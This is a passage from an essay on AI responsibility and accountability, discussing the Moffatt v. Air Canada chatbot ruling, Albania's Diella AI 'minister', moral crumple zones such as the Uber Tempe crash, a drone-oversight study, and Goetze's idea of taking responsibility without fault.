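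Retraining the system on salty images and ships at odd angles should help with those cases but may make it worse at others, so the retrained system has to pass its old tests as well as new ones. Removing the system makes sense if it cannot meet the standard or if nobody can find out why it failed, but the owner then needs another way to avoid collisions. Before changing anything, the owner should save a copy of the version that failed, because retraining could destroy evidence the inquiry needs.

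An employer can respond in much the same way to an employee who makes a serious mistake, by correcting her, limiting her duties, sending her on a course or dismissing her. These measures can be ways of holding her responsible, which raises the question of whether they can also hold an AI system responsible.

Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, argues that people might be able to hold AI systems responsible in some sense. He focuses on how people direct their responses to wrongdoing, and accepts that this falls short of the responsibility we ascribe to human moral agents. He notes that we already fine companies, although a company can hardly respond to punishment as a person should. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, describes the more common view that robots cannot be morally responsible, partly because it seems senseless to hold them accountable.

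In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) considers Thomas Hellström's similar proposal that a system trained with rewards and penalties may be sensitive to something like praise and blame. Goetze replies that retraining such a system is more like retraining a badly raised dog to control its dangerous impulses. When we blame someone, we also tell them that they did wrong and try to get them to recognise the moral reasons they ignored. A penalty in training may change what a system does without doing either.

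Goetze has the better argument. Suppose the crewless ship had instead carried a human lookout who fell asleep, and its owner then fitted an alarm that made this impossible in future. The lookout would still owe the sailors' families an apology, whereas the avoidance system owes them nothing more if lens washers make another collision just as unlikely. Tigard's comparison with companies is not close enough to change this, because a company has managers who can understand why a court fined it.

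A language model could write the families an apology, but the apology would not commit anyone to paying compensation, and the model might repeat the mistake unless someone changed the system.

Correcting or removing a system is therefore maintenance, although it resembles accountability in that the system's past work affects what people let it do next. A company would mislead people if it presented the removal of a system as a punishment. Customers might feel that justice had been done, even though nobody had asked why the company used the system.

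### The airline's chatbot

This is an example of the main practical objection to calling AI systems responsible, which is that the word helps people shift blame. Those in charge can use it to protect themselves.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, he went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline did not accept applications after the trip. Moffatt paid the full fare in both directions and applied for a refund within a week. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

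In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled largely in Moffatt's favour. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean "in effect" that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, though the airline had not put it that way. He called this "a remarkable submission".

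Rivers reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. As a company selling a service, Air Canada had a duty to Moffatt to take reasonable care that its information was accurate, and it had not done so. The airline could not explain why customers should trust the linked page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of the website against another. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot and would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare. Rivers ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including $650.88 in damages.

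Rivers did not need to consider whether the chatbot had a task, and saying that it did would not have helped Air Canada. If the chatbot's task was to give customers accurate information about fares, it failed, and one of the things Moffatt had to prove was that the information was inaccurate.

The decision leaves open how much care is enough. Air Canada supplied no information about how its chatbot worked, so Rivers had no evidence of testing or monitoring to assess. A company that had carefully tested its chatbot could argue that it had met its duty despite one wrong answer. That is a better argument than blaming the chatbot, because the company would be defending its own conduct.

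### Albania's virtual minister

Governments can also give an AI system a title that makes it harder to see who is in charge. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister who would oversee public contracts for goods and services. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports that he promised Diella would be immune to bribes and intimidation and that tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption". According to Pérez's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026), Albania's National Agency for Information Society originally built Diella as a chatbot, using technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

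The legal basis was the presidential decree that appointed Rama as prime minister, which also made him responsible for creating and operating Diella. He therefore had to answer for the system, although the title of minister suggested that Diella would answer for itself. If Diella defended a decision in parliament, resigned over it or stood trial for taking a bribe, as a human minister can, nobody would be held to account.

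The assignment was also too vague to judge. "Overseeing procurement" could mean checking every bid, choosing the winners or answering questions from companies. "Free from corruption" is a poor standard because successful fraud often stays hidden. It is doubtful that this announcement gave Diella a task under the working definition.

Criticism grew during Diella's first year. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, called the system a smokescreen for a scheme to divert public money. bne IntelliNews' *Albanian actor says government used her likeness for 'AI minister'* (2026) reports that the actor Anila Bisha sued the government, alleging that it had used her face and voice for Diella without permission. According to Tirana Times, the government's media agency called the lawsuit meaningless but welcomed the chance to settle it in court.

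By September 2026, the agency that built Diella was under investigation for alleged bid-rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The allegations concern the agency and do not show that Diella approved a corrupt contract, but they do point to a weakness in Rama's promise. Even if nobody can bribe the software, someone can bribe the people who configure it or supply its data. An official can also rig a tender before any bids arrive by writing requirements that only one company can meet.

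The government has since described a more modest role for AI. In the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* ("The new model of centralised procurement"), technology supports every step but people make the decisions. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that the government used a video of Diella to introduce this model. Rama has also announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni. The agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* quotes the economy minister as aiming to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year. This suggests that when the minister spoke, AI was not yet doing the work Rama had announced for Diella.

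Leaving decisions to people improves on the original announcement, provided the public can find out which official made each one. If Diella's name appears on a contract instead of an official's, a losing bidder still won't know whom to ask for an explanation.

### Blaming the nearest person

Blame can also fall on a person who had little control over what happened. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The person beside the machine is easy to notice, while the decisions that made it dangerous may have been made years earlier in another city. Porter and colleagues describe a legal version, the "liability sink", which arises partly because the nearest person is often the easiest to sue.

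Their real example is the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver on board to intervene if necessary. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge the Uber division developing the car, and nobody else was held criminally liable, although the engineering failures were well documented.

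Porter and colleagues say that the driver had certainly been negligent, but they object that her conviction can hide what Uber did wrong. They mention inadequate measures to reduce the risk, a poor safety culture, and a failure to employ engineers with the right safety knowledge. The driver's guilty plea does not excuse Uber, and recognising Uber's failures need not excuse her, because blame is not a fixed amount to be shared out.

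A written assignment can create a crumple zone if the task owner is careless. The invoice system described earlier sends every suspected duplicate to the duty clerk. If 200 arrive on the day of a payment run and the clerk misses one, the assignment names the clerk, but the finance director gave one person too much to check. The four criteria for a good assignment therefore have to apply to the system and to everyone it passes a case to.

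Doctors face a similar problem when an AI system recommends a treatment. The hospital may expect the doctor to catch any mistake while encouraging her to trust the system. Porter and colleagues cite a recommendation that, until product liability law changes, hospitals should use only AI tools that present information without recommending what to do. This would protect doctors, but it could deprive patients of good advice. At Penda Health's clinics, for example, clinical officers made fewer mistakes when an AI program checked their decisions. A hospital could instead keep the recommendations and agree in advance to bear the cost when a doctor reasonably follows a bad one.

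### An overseer with only one option

An overseer who can only approve what a system recommends is especially likely to become a crumple zone. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how such restrictions affect the overseer's sense of responsibility by asking 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone, using ten 40-second flight videos.

Thirty seconds into each video, a sound signalled a problem such as bad weather. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI system left all six actions available or greyed out some as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the first nine flights it always left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that every participant would experience at least one crash.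 The participants then rated their own responsibility, the AI system's and its developer's on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | One option | Two, four or six options |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' sense of their own responsibility | Lower | Higher, with no significant difference between the three groups |
| Sense of having caused the outcome and of understanding the situation | Weaker | Stronger |
| Correct decisions in the first nine flights | More | Fewer, with no significant difference between the three groups |
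| Time taken to decide | Shorter | Longer |

The participants with one option could still reject it, but did so in only about 3% of their decisions. Faas and colleagues call rejection a "pseudo-choice" because doing nothing could not save the drone.

The ratings of the developer did not differ significantly between the groups. The paper's abstract describes the ratings of the AI system as unchanged too, but its results report a significant difference between the groups with one and six options. This inconsistency makes the study weak evidence on whether people shift responsibility to the AI system when they lose the ability to choose.

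The participants' sense of responsibility may also have been a poor guide to what they could control. Nobody could have prevented the last crash, however many actions were available. If the participants were thinking mainly about that crash, those with more options felt more responsible for something they were equally unable to prevent. They may instead have felt more responsible because they had made more mistakes in the earlier flights. The participants were also not trained drone operators, and no real drone could crash.

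The study measured how responsible the overseers felt, but a crumple zone depends on how other people judge them. An overseer who had only one option may feel that the crash was not her fault, while her employer points to a log showing that she approved the action. The log should therefore record the options she had as well as the one she chose.

Faas and colleagues found that accuracy improved only when people had no choice left. This makes their advice less useful than it sounds, since they suggest that designers can remove bad options as long as they leave people a meaningful choice. They therefore question whether the law should require human oversight in such cases. A drone company may have good reason to leave its overseer only one option if that prevents crashes, but it has then made the decision for her. Her job description should say that the company, not she, answers for the result.

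### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Sometimes an inquiry finds that nobody was at fault. Suppose the ship's owner cleaned the cameras on schedule, the manufacturer tested the system thoroughly, and the operator raised the alarm at once, but a freak combination of waves and salt still led to the collision. The sailors' families would have no one to blame, but they would still need help and an explanation.

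Goetze argues that people connected with the system should take responsibility in such cases, even though they are not to blame. The idea comes from ordinary life. If a child angrily pours hot gravy over a cousin at a family dinner, we expect the parents to apologise, check that the cousin is all right and help clean up. We would think badly of them if they only told the child off, as a stranger at the next table might. Goetze also uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We expect him to feel a special regret and want to do something about it.

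Goetze explains these cases by "moral entanglement", which arises when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and the behaviour of another person or thing begins. Parents are entangled with a child because they have shaped the child, who still acts independently, and developers are entangled with a system in a similar way. They choose its training data, set the goals it is rewarded for reaching and decide when its training is complete, so their intentions influence its behaviour even when they could not have predicted it. Their expertise gives them a further reason to act, because they are often best placed to anticipate harm and correct the system.

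Taking responsibility means accepting some of the duties that a person at fault would have. After the collision, the companies could apologise to the families, pay compensation, explain what happened and change the system. Goetze adds that developers may sometimes have to do more, such as giving up a military contract. The same connection to a system entitles developers to some credit when it does good.

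One reason for the proposal is that people who have suffered harm need someone to respond, whether or not anyone was at fault. Another is that it is often unclear how far our agency extends, and Goetze follows the philosopher Susan Wolf in thinking it a virtue to accept responsibility for somewhat more than is clearly our fault. Goetze prefers the proposal to strict liability, under which a company may have to pay even if no one proves it was at fault, because a legal rule does not tell us how to judge the people involved.

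But the families cannot rely on other people's virtue, because they may need money for years and a company can refuse to pay if its duty is only moral. Strict liability or compulsory insurance would give them a claim they could enforce. The law and Goetze's proposal serve different purposes, and the families would benefit from both.

It is also hard to say how much each person owes. Goetze thinks the duty is stronger when the connection matters more to someone's identity, which is why parents owe more for their children than citizens do for their country. This works badly for companies, because an engineer who loves her work would owe the families more than a colleague who did the same job only for the salary. It would be fairer to consider how much influence each person had over the system and how much they gained from it. By that measure, the companies owe much more than any individual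 engineer.

Companies could also misuse the idea. A chief executive who announces that the company "takes full responsibility" may sound generous while discouraging people from asking whether it was negligent. The companies should help the families immediately, but the inquiry into causes and duties has to continue, because if someone neglected the cameras, the families are owed a different kind of apology.

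The operator on shore may feel much as the lorry driver does, because she saw the collision coming and could not stop it. She might want to write to the families, and they might be glad to hear from her. But her employer should not make her apologise on its behalf, because that would make her a crumple zone, taking the blame for the failure even though the inquiry had cleared her.
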